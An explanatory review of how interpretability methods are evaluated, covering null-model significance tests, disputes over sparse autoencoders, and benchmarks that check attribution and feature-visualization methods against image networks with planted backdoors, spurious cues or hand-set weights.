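*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" regions in the salmon's brain because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem and that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, state its uncertainty, and test it against a null model.

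A null model is a network that lacks the mechanism in question but is otherwise similar, such as one with random weights. Let T_obs be the score of an explanation of the real network. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on B null models, counts how many score at least as high, and computes

p = (1 + number of null scores ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

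The paper demonstrates the test on probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's activations), not on sparse autoencoders. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the random versions. The paper doesn't conclude that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, because much of it is already present in the token embeddings.

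What a significant result means depends on the null model. If a trained network scores significantly higher than a fully random one, the architecture alone doesn't explain its score. Keeping the trained embeddings in the random network also tests whether the embeddings explain it. On place names, probes predicted latitude and longitude fairly well from the embeddings alone (R² of about 0.45), and passing the embeddings through random layers made the predictions worse. Probes on the last trained layers did significantly better than probes on the random ones, which is evidence that those trained layers contribute something.

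Rejecting a null model doesn't rule out other explanations. The paper gives the example of a network that copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. A researcher can distinguish between them by setting A to 1 when X is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Until someone runs such a test, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. For autoencoders, this would mean reporting how features vary between seeds instead of presenting one set as the model's features.

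The paper says that these checks need not take much computing time, but they would for sparse autoencoders, because each null model requires training a new autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each of theirs on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, twenty null models for a single layer would take about ten days.

### Replies in defense of sparse autoencoders

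Several defenders accept the experiments but dispute how much follows from them. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks considered Heap and colleagues' results valid but thought the description procedure partly explained them. The report is second-hand, but the suggestion is reasonable. A harder test could include passages where the described word appears but the feature is inactive. Features that respond to context might then score differently from those that respond to a single token.

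Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also distinguished trained networks from random ones. In one, description scores did so for a one-layer language model. In the other, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues argue that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way that most words are. If they are right, the chess result shows that autoencoders can find learned structure, but it doesn't validate description scores for language models.

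Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both say they are criticizing the evaluation methods, not sparse autoencoders themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see the failures on synthetic data as a reason to design better autoencoders, since the linear classifiers show how much autoencoders could improve.

Paulo and Belrose make a more modest claim for an autoencoder's features. They call them a "pragmatically useful decomposition", one of many ways to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, disagreement between seeds is not troubling. But researchers then can't use an autoencoder to certify that a model lacks some dangerous feature, because a feature missing from one autoencoder might appear in the next. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that usefulness also has to be judged against a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues propose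 that anyone who presents a new design also train the three partly random versions as baselines and report the gap on each score separately.

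## Comparing normal networks with networks given known faults

A display that changes completely when every weight is randomized can still miss a single flaw in a working network. To test for this, researchers train some networks normally and others with a deliberate fault, such as reliance on a watermark, and check whether the display distinguishes the two groups. They know what the display should reveal because they chose the fault, even though they can't explain the rest of the network. This test is harder to pass than full weight randomization because a faulty network may still classify nearly every ordinary image correctly.

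### The anomaly score

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained 12 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet with the same settings and different random seeds. They compared these reference networks with 24 others of the same design. Ten of the 24 had what they call stark anomalies, most of which clearly lower accuracy on ordinary test images:

- three networks trained on noisy images
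- six trained on adversarial examples
- one trained on images with altered textures, which made it rely more on shape

The other 14 had subtle anomalies, which mainly affect unusual images or a few classes:

- six networks with a backdoor, meaning that a particular trigger pattern makes the network give a wrong answer
- four with a spurious cue, the number of the correct class printed in the corner of 10 to 100% of the training images
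- three trained without any images of one class
- one trained on photographs with blurred faces

The team tested integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and one feature visualization method, caricatures. A caricature shows how a whole layer responds to an image x. If f(x) is the list of the layer's activations on x, the method searches for an image x′ that maximizes the dot product f(x′)·f(x). The resulting image exaggerates whatever the layer responded to in x.

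Displays differ somewhat between normal networks too, so Denain and Steinhardt measured each difference relative to that variation. Let z be the display for the network under test, z₁ to zₙ the displays for the reference networks on the same image, and d the distance between two displays. The anomaly score is

A = (mean of d(z, zᵢ) over all references) / (mean of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs of references)

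For d they used LPIPS, a measure computed from another network's activations that agrees well with human judgments of similarity.

Suppose the distances between three references' displays are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.3. If a new network's display is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 away from them, its mean distance is 0.6 and its score is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Scoring each reference against the other two gives 0.83, 1 and 1.17, so a score of 2 stands out. A network at a mean distance of 0.33 would score 1.1, which is within the references' range.

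Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 ordinary ImageNet images, and for caricatures also over seven layers. They counted a method as detecting a network if the network's average was higher than those of all 12 normal reference networks. Another normal network would have roughly a 1 in 13 chance of scoring above all 12, so a single detection could be due to chance.

### Which faults the displays revealed

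| Method | Stark (10) | Backdoor (6) | Spurious cue (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three methods missed only one stark case, a network trained with extremely small adversarial changes, which may hardly differ from a normal network. Finding the other stark cases has little practical use, because an ordinary accuracy test would usually find them too.

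Caricatures and integrated gradients had nearly opposite results on backdoors and spurious cues, so neither method is more sensitive overall. Caricatures flagged all six backdoored networks even though the 50 images didn't contain the triggers, so the backdoors must have changed how the networks processed ordinary images. A reader who saw an unusual caricature would still not know what the trigger was.

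Some of these counts depend on the distance measure. With two other versions of LPIPS, guided backpropagation detected one backdoored network and five backdoored networks, respectively, instead of four. It also detected one of the three networks with a missing class. With one version, caricatures of a single layer detected the network trained on blurred faces.

The failures on missing classes are weaker evidence than they seem. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random sample of 50 images has about a 5% chance of including any given class. If removing backpacks from the training data hardly changes how a network processes a picture of a dog, a faithful display of that processing should hardly change either. Denain and Steinhardt suggest something similar for caricatures, since most features are probably shared between classes.

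### Finding the affected images

Their second experiment avoids this problem by including images on which the faulty network should behave unusually. For each subtle anomaly, they took 40 ordinary images and 40 affected ones, such as images that show the missing class or contain the trigger. They measured how often a random affected image had a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. Chance would give 0.5, and they treated anything from 0.4 to 0.6 as indistinguishable from chance.

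All four attribution methods scored at least 0.94 on every backdoor and between 0.76 and 0.87 on blurred faces. Caricatures of most layers did badly on backdoors, but those of the deepest layer scored between 0.69 and 0.93. For missing classes, only 2 of 33 results exceeded 0.7, both for a breed of spaniel. Over half of all results were in the chance range.

Integrated gradients detected only one backdoored network from ordinary images, but its maps changed clearly when the images contained the trigger. The method therefore works much better for someone who already has an input that triggers the fault.

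The results for spurious cues are harder to explain. Integrated gradients scored 0.77 to 0.85 when the cue had appeared in 10 to 50% of the training images, but only 0.42 when it had appeared in all of them. This may be because a network trained only on images with a label in the corner also behaves strangely when the label is absent, so its maps look unusual for images with and without the label.

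Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy, so they treat a failure as strong evidence that a method isn't sensitive enough and a pass as weak evidence in its favor. The tests are easy because the reference networks differ only in their random seeds. Real networks also differ in design and training, which would make a fault harder to notice. Denain and Steinhardt did not test images that maximize a single unit, which don't depend on any input image.

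### Recovering a known trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did test such images in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They implanted twelve triggers in a ResNet-50, each of which tends to make it choose a particular wrong class. Four were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that leads to "bullfrog". Four were styles that cover the whole image, such as jellybeans, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that leads to "cicada".

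They first tested 16 attribution methods on 100 images that already contained a patch, using the ResNet-50 and a second network, VGG-19. They measured the correlation between each method's map and the patch's true location. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

This need not contradict the high scores for backdoors in Denain and Steinhardt's second experiment, because the two studies tested different things. A map can change noticeably when a trigger appears without being concentrated on the trigger. Correlation with the whole patch is also a strict measure, because a map that marked only the emoji's smile would score poorly but might still alert a reader.

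Casper and colleagues then tested seven existing feature synthesis methods and two of their own. These methods construct images from scratch, so they don't need an example of the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for some of the methods.

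| Images shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximization of the class output, image built from spatial frequencies | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Activation maximization of the class output, image drawn by a small pattern-producing network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Activation maximization of ten inner units, drawn by the same kind of network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
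| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The methods in the first two rows maximize the same output units of the same network but represent the image differently. People did no better than guessing with one, while 97% identified the smiley emoji with the other. The network therefore did respond to the emoji, and whether people could see this depended largely on how the image was represented. Even the better method failed on some triggers. Only 1% of people identified a strawberry patch from its images, far fewer than would have by guessing, so the images must have misled them.

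Activation maximization produces an image that strongly activates a chosen output. The output for "bullfrog" responds to bullfrogs as well as to the emoji, so that image may show only a bullfrog. Robust feature-level adversaries are patches that make the network choose "bullfrog" when added to a picture of something else. This difference may be why they did better, especially with objects.

### The 2024 competition

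The researchers then invited others to beat the 49% achieved by all nine methods together. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that one entry set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong answer without resembling the target class. Another entry, Prototype Generation, used a form of activation maximization. Its developers confirmed that maximizing the class output tended to hide the triggers behind stronger features of the real class. They changed the objective and required varied images, but this only partly solved the problem.

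The competition also included four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Entrants could use any method to find them. The record-setting entry and *TextCAVs* (2024) found all four, two other entries found three, and one found only the spoon.

*TextCAVs* displays words instead of pictures. It translates a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations and measures how much moving in that direction raises the class score. It then lists the words to which the altered network is more sensitive than a normal ImageNet network. The record-setting entry also compared the altered network with a normal one. Having a normal network is a considerable advantage, because someone inspecting an unfamiliar network may have no normal version of it. Entrants also knew that there were secret triggers and what kind of thing each one was.

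*TextCAVs* ranked only third for helping members of the public recognize the 12 original triggers, according to the organizers' page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. So a method can work well for its developer and less well for someone who sees only its output.

By the end of the competition, at least one method had helped people recover each of the patch and object triggers, but style triggers remained hard to find. Casper and colleagues can't tell whether the methods fail to capture styles or people fail to recognize them in the results. A picture made from the known style, as in the proposed experiment with yellow stripes, could help tell which explanation is right.

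### Cues the user does not suspect

Someone auditing a network usually doesn't have a list of eight possible faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined this situation using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained networks to associate one class with a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

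They confirmed each fault before testing any display. They took images that the network didn't already place in the affected class, added the cue, and measured how often the network switched to that class. They counted a network as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

The attribution methods did fairly well when the cue was known and visible. For faulty networks shown hand X-rays with the tag, the similarity (SSIM) between the attribution map and a map marking only the tag ranged from 0.65 for the plain gradient to 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But the maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, also had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 with the tag-only map across the three tasks, so a user could wrongly conclude that a normal network relied on the tag. No attribution method reliably revealed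 the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

The team compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on images without the cue, to represent a user who doesn't suspect it. They conclude that such a user couldn't detect the fault from the maps, but their figures only partly support this. For guided backpropagation, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75, so the maps looked alike. For the other three methods, it was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity by the paper's own guide. Noisy maps from two normal networks might differ just as much, so these numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline like the one the anomaly score provides.

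Their experiment with people is more convincing. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some of them knew about possible spurious cues. The study tested attribution maps from SmoothGrad, a ranking of the most influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a network relies on a concept the user specifies.

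Participants who had not been warned about cues gave the faulty networks a median rating of 3 when they saw any of the three explanations and 4 when they saw none. The explanations may have made them a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the networks. Among participants who had been warned, only those who saw TCAV results rejected the faulty networks, with a median rating of 2. The median stayed at 3 for those who saw SmoothGrad results, even though they knew what kind of problem to look for.

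Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations can contain evidence of a fault that people don't notice. They trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks for each of three cues, using simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on those from the other 30. Given integrated gradients maps, the classifier identified the faulty networks with 72 to 83% accuracy on one dataset and about 99 to 100% on the other. On the second dataset, it was nearly perfect even for images that had no cue and belonged to an unaffected class.

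This is good evidence that the maps of faulty networks differ systematically from those of normal ones. It doesn't show that anyone could find an unsuspected fault, because the classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly the same fault. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier needs this prior knowledge.

They also found that SSIM hardly distinguished a perfect method from pure noise on invented maps. The similarity between "faulty" and "normal" maps was 0.991 for the perfect method and 0.996 for noise. Their classifier did distinguish the two, with 82% accuracy for the perfect method and 51% for noise.

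An attribution map of one image also can't mark a cue that is absent from that image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a classifier that had learned to rely on an artificial patch. The paper's method instead marks the parts of training images that influenced a prediction, and it gave the patch more weight as the classifier's reliance on the patch grew. This could help users find cues they didn't suspect, but only if they have the training data.

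### Tests on newer vision models

No one appears to have repeated Denain and Steinhardt's full comparison on vision transformers, the design behind many newer image models, though some recent studies use parts of it. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compared two versions of a small digit classifier, one 94% accurate and the other 98%. Standard methods for extracting concepts, including sparse autoencoders, didn't reveal the difference. One reason is that these methods show the images that activate a concept most, while the two versions differed on less clear-cut digits.

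Kondapaneni and colleagues' method, RDX, searches for groups of images that one network represents as similar and the other doesn't. When they removed "spotted wing" from a bird classifier's 112 concepts, RDX showed that the altered version mixed spotted and unspotted wings. The concept-extraction method they show for comparison produced nearly identical displays for both versions, and neither display was related to spots. RDX also scored higher on a numerical measure, but this is weak evidence because the measure counts pairs of images that are closer in one network than in the other, which is what RDX searches for. Kondapaneni and colleagues also applied RDX to larger models such as DINO and DINOv2, whose true differences are unknown.

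*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces a much larger benchmark, with 130 models and 18 kinds of fault. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector and lowers the object's score when a chosen attribute is missing. For example, a bird detector might respond fully only to birds on a beach. This gives precise control over the fault, but places it in the rule that combines the detectors, not in learned weights. The benchmark is therefore much better suited to testing descriptions of a model's behavior than displays of its internal units.

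The largest recent comparisons of attribution methods don't use known faults. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tests 13 methods on eight ordinary pretrained networks, including transformers. It scores localization using outlines of the objects, which has the same weakness as using bounding boxes.

### How closely planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted triggers are probably easier to find than most natural faults in one respect, because networks tend to associate them strongly with the wrong answer. In Casper and colleagues' network, the patches worked 92 to 98% of the time. The object triggers worked only 31 to 43% of the time and are more realistic, since ordinary networks also learn to associate forks with food. With several methods, people identified the object triggers more often than the patches, so a weaker association didn't always make a trigger harder to find. Casper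 and colleagues describe success on their benchmark as one piece of evidence about a method's usefulness, and the competition report calls it a "basic sanity check".

Detection also depends on the kind of fault. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found that these networks process small fixed patches differently from faint patterns spread across an image. A method that finds one kind may therefore miss the other. In Denain and Steinhardt's study, the faults that the displays failed to detect were the missing classes and blurred faces, which were also the most like everyday problems with data.

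The faults in a normally trained network aren't known in advance, but researchers can check a suspected one by intervening. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that a transformer used graffiti as evidence for the class "freight car". Ablating the graffiti feature reduced the network's reliance on graffiti with little loss of overall accuracy. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automatically found the same cue in a widely used transformer, along with bird feeders as a cue for "hummingbird". Both cues matched earlier findings. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) removed one piece of an image at a time and found that networks often relied on watermarks and backgrounds.

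These checks can confirm that a cue is real, but they can't show how many other cues a method missed. Researchers can count the misses when they plant the faults themselves, at least for the kinds of fault they think to plant.

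## Image networks and attribution tests with weights set by hand

A network trained on images with a planted watermark may use both the watermark and the rest of the picture, so an attribution map that highlights both could be correct. A stricter test also requires knowing what the network doesn't use. Researchers have built such tests by making only certain features of the training data informative, or by setting the network's weights by hand.

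### Making only one feature informative

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, first weaken the link between the original images and their labels. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5, the labels are random, so nothing in the original images predicts them. They then add a feature that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every positive image. A network that does much better than 50% on new images must be using the watermark.

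The first step is necessary because a network can ignore a feature that predicts the label perfectly. In an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, the background always matched the class, and its designers assumed that a correct attribution map would mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on that dataset did well when given only the animal, only the background, or both.

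Their answer key includes every region that an added feature could change, in either class. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could recognize a negative image by the missing watermark at the top, so an attribution map that marks the empty top edge may be right.

The team trained 100 ResNet-34 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, with r = 0.5. The added feature was a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. For the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured how much of each map's total attribution fell inside the altered region:

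Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The result should be close to 100%, while random scores would give roughly the region's share of the image. None of the five methods consistently came close. The best was SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. On average, it put 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image.

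Some of the failures would matter a lot in practice. The maps often marked a watermark when it was present, but when the clue was the watermark's absence, they missed the region where it would have been. SHAP also gave more attribution to more visible watermarks, so it worked best on artifacts that a person might notice anyway.

In another experiment, the original photographs kept some of their predictive value. With r = 0.8, for example, a perfect network may use the bird as well as the added feature, but a Shapley value calculation still assigns the altered region at least 1.5 − r, or 70%, of the credit. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as it should, but its attributions to the other features showed no such trend.

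Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which some language networks use to combine information from different words. They changed beer reviews so that the articles "a" and "the" were the only clue to the label. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so someone looking at the weights would not have noticed that the network depended on them. The weights may still have accurately recorded the attention step, because the network had already mixed information from neighboring words before that step.

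### What the training data leave open

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that designing the data doesn't guarantee that a network uses all the intended features and no others. They trained a network on images in which objects at the center and at the edge were both supposed to matter. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful attribution map would leave out the center, so a test based on the intended features would give it a lower score.

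This objection only partly applies to Zhou and colleagues' test. A map that marks just one corner of a watermark still gets an Attr% of 100, so the test doesn't require the network to use the whole watermark. More seriously, high accuracy doesn't prove that the rest of the image has no effect. Suppose a network's score for the positive class is 10w + 9h, where w is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and h is some property of the bird that ranges from −1 to 1. The score always has the same sign as w, so accuracy is perfect, but h can change the score almost as much as w can. A map that marks the bird would be faithful but get a low Attr%.

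Training on random labels should discourage a large h, because a large h makes the network less confident on about half of the images. A smaller influence could remain, and nobody knows how much of SHAP's missing 31 points it accounts for.

*Feature salience* (2026) runs a newer watermark test on networks trained in three ways: with the watermark tied to the class, with it balanced between the classes, and with no watermarks. It compares five attribution methods with two baselines that ignore the network, and concludes that a feature's salience, not its usefulness for the task, drives the explanations. This is a good reason not to treat a highlighted watermark as proof that the network learned to rely on it. The maps may still be accurate, though, because a network can react to a conspicuous mark that doesn't help it with the task.

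### A network that counts colors

Zhang and colleagues avoid the uncertainty by choosing the weights as well as the data. Their main network names the most common color among several colored patches on a dark gray background. It first has to recognize exact colors, which are triples of whole numbers from 0 to 255. Two layers of ReLUs can check whether a whole number x is greater than i:

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

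This gives 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. A number equals N if it is greater than N − 1 but not greater than N, so the next step is

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x))

A detector for the color (R, G, B) combines three of these checks:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

For the orange (255, 127, 0), a pixel that matches on all three numbers gives 3 − 2 = 1, and one that matches on only two gives 0. Later layers add up the detector's output over the image, so each class score is the number of pixels of that color. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many weights as ResNet-8, a small standard design.

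The design determines the correct attributions. Pixels of the target color raise that color's probability, pixels of the other patch colors lower it, and the background has no effect. Trained networks can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any color outside the design and feed into the counts through random weights.

The key treats all the patch pixels as equally important, which is right for the counts but not for the probabilities. If an image had three pixels of the target color, two of a second color and one of a third, slightly increasing the second color's count would lower the target's probability about 2.7 times as much as the same increase in the third's. Even though the designers knew every weight, they had to decide whether an attribution should describe the counts or the probabilities.

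### Which attribution methods failed

Zhang and colleagues scored each map on precision, the share of its attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, how fully it covers those pixels. They combined the two into an F1 score and set the pass mark at 0.5.

| Method | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | When the test checked positive or negative scores separately | When the test ignored signs |
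| LIME, which scores whole segments of an image | With segments from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | With segments from Quickshift or SAM |
| Integrated gradients | With a black baseline | With the background color as the baseline |
| Occlusion | With a black baseline | With the background color as the baseline |
| Grad-CAM, IBA and ExPerturb | – | When the test covered only positive features and used a blurred answer key |

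DeepSHAP found the patches but gave positive and negative scores to neighboring pixels of nearly the same color. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score, so it must misscore part of any segment that contains both patch and background. Better segments fixed much of this problem. With segments from Quickshift, LIME would have failed at a pass mark of 0.6, but with segments from SAM, a large segmentation network, it passed at that level too.

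The black baseline distorted the integrated gradients and occlusion results because the true background was (20, 20, 20), not (0, 0, 0). Replacing a background pixel with black introduces a color the network wasn't designed for. Where the extra channels are active, this can change the output and make the background appear to matter.

Using the true background color as the baseline clearly improved both methods, but for integrated gradients the arithmetic guarantees part of the improvement. The background pixels now match the baseline, like the black pixels around an MNIST digit, so they get a score of zero and all the attribution must fall on the patches, whatever the weights are. In a photograph, nobody knows which color, if any, means "nothing here", so I would not expect the same improvement.

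The pass mark is also low. A map that gives every pixel the same score has a recall of 1, so it passes if the patches cover at least a third of the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the test only to reject the claim that a method is faithful for every network of a given kind. They also show behavior that looks similar on a trained VGG-16, but the correct attributions for that network are unknown.

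They also used the network to check the popular tests that add or delete pixels in the order given by an attribution map. They compared each test's ranking of the attribution methods with the answer key's. When the network reacted unpredictably to unfamiliar colors, the rank correlation was 0.02 for inserting pixels and 0.47 for deleting them. Without those reactions, it was 0.42 and 0.61. This supports the old complaint that a score may drop only because the altered image is strange. But the insertion test ranked the methods poorly even without those reactions, so strangeness isn't the only problem.

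Failure on a network like this may be weak evidence that a method fails on trained ones, because this network's detectors are unusually abrupt. The orange detector outputs zero when a pixel's three values differ from the target by a total of 1 or more. Its gradient is zero for nearly every other color, so activation maximization starting from random noise would almost always have no gradient to follow and would fail to find orange, even though the unit detects nothing else. Trained units often respond more gradually. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they didn't test transformers.

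### When either of two causes would be enough

Counting is a convenient task because each pixel adds its own share to the total. Attribution is harder to define when two inputs can each produce the output alone. Consider

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, this is the logical function OR, because y is 1 when at least one input is 1. There is nothing hidden about the mechanism, but reasonable methods disagree about the contributions:

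| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in y when only that input is set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in y when only that input goes from 0 to 1, with the other at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient is zero because 1 − x₁ − x₂ is −1, so the ReLU is off and a tiny change in either input doesn't change y. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 inside the ReLU, so y is still 1. y falls to 0 only when both inputs are set to 0.

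For integrated gradients, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, with shared value α. Then y = 2α until α reaches ½, and it stays at 1 afterward. The gradient for each input is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each input's score is 1 × ½ = 0.5. The scores add up to the total change in y, as completeness requires.

These answers are all correct about the network. The zeros are correct if the question is whether either input was necessary, the ones are correct if the question is whether either was sufficient, and the halves divide the credit between the two inputs.

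A user who mistakes one kind of answer for another might take the score of 0.5 to mean that removing x₁ would lower the output, which is false. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general version of this for methods that, like integrated gradients, satisfy completeness and a linearity condition. A positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Two networks can have the same attributions and still behave completely differently when the input changes.

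Zhou and colleagues point out that the deletion test also fails on OR. When both inputs are on, removing one doesn't change the output, so the test wrongly counts whichever input is removed first as useless. This redundancy is probably common in image networks, since half of a watermark may identify a class just as well as the whole.

### Independent checks on curve detectors

*AttributionLab* tested attribution maps, not feature visualizations. The best evidence for feature visualization comes from a trained network, Inception-V1. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of its units in *Curve Detectors*. Activation maximization produced pictures of curves for all ten, each at its own orientation. The team chose these units partly because artificial curves are easy to draw, so they could test the interpretation without relying on more visualizations.

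Many of the photographs that most activated one unit showed clocks. Someone who saw only those photographs could have concluded that the unit detected clocks, but its optimized image suggested a curve. When the team drew plain curves on a computer, some activated the unit by as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The drawings that activated it most had an orientation and curvature similar to those in the optimized image. This test, which was independent of activation maximization, confirmed that the optimized image described the unit better than the photographs did.

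Cammarata and colleagues also tested whether the unit responded to any shape with lines in the right direction. They drew angles, which activated it less than curves, and found that the response grew as they rounded the corner. In another test, they rotated photographs that activated the units. As the curve turned away from a unit's preferred orientation, that unit's response faded and another's rose. Color and brightness had little effect on the responses.

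The evidence from ordinary photographs is less clear. Nick Cammarata labeled more than 800 images as containing a matching curve, an imperfect one, an opposing one or none, without seeing how strongly each activated the unit. Strong activations nearly always came from images with curves. But most activations are weak, and when the team weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the total.

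Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labeling errors and noise. They found faint curves in many of the images labeled as having none, but they used a display that itself relies on feature visualization. Their explanation may well be correct, but this finding can't count as independent support for feature visualization, and the drawn curves are much better evidence.

The drawings also showed things that a single optimized image would miss. Tiny changes in a curve's orientation or radius sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations. In earlier layers, curve detectors also responded, though more weakly, to curves facing the opposite way, which an image made to maximize the activation may not show. Photographs suggested that a unit in a later layer detected the tops of cups and pans, though it had first looked like a detector for upward curves with some confusing extra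 responses.

### A curve circuit written by hand

Researchers who understand how a circuit works should be able to build another that does the same job. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried this with the curve detectors. They used optimized images to label the units in each layer, then read the weights between them. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, the circuit has about 50,000 weights but a fairly simple structure. Simple edge filters feed into detectors for short lines, which feed into detectors for longer lines and early curves. Those feed into the final curve detectors. At each step, a unit has positive weights to detectors that lie along its own shape. Much of the circuit repeats the same pattern at different orientations, so understanding one curve detector explains most of the others.

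One of the researchers then wrote a new version using a small Python program, which filled in the weights for hundreds of units across five layers (Olah, 2020, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*). Shah reports that the researcher didn't look at the original weights while setting the new ones. This makes the result more convincing, since copying the weights would have reproduced the behavior without requiring any understanding of it.

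The handwritten units approximated the learned units' responses to synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations. According to Shah, the handwritten units were less robust to colors and textures. So the researchers understood how the circuit detects the shape of a curve, but had not reproduced everything that lets it find curves in photographs.

How well Inception-V1 classifies images with the handwritten circuit in place is harder to establish. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, that the researchers inserted the handwritten units and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. Nanda gives no number, and the same list includes how much performance one can recover as an open problem. *Curve Circuits* highlights a comparison of the units' responses to drawn curves. A successful replacement would be stronger evidence, because later layers would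 have to work with the new units on real photographs. Judging its success would require the network's accuracy both with the handwritten units and with the curve detectors simply removed. If removing them barely reduced accuracy, almost any replacement would seem to work.

Even a perfect replacement would show only that the handwritten algorithm is sufficient, not that the learned circuit uses the same steps. The researchers' reading of the learned weights is separate evidence that the circuit does use them. Interventions can provide further evidence. For example, Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, as expected from the proposed circuit.

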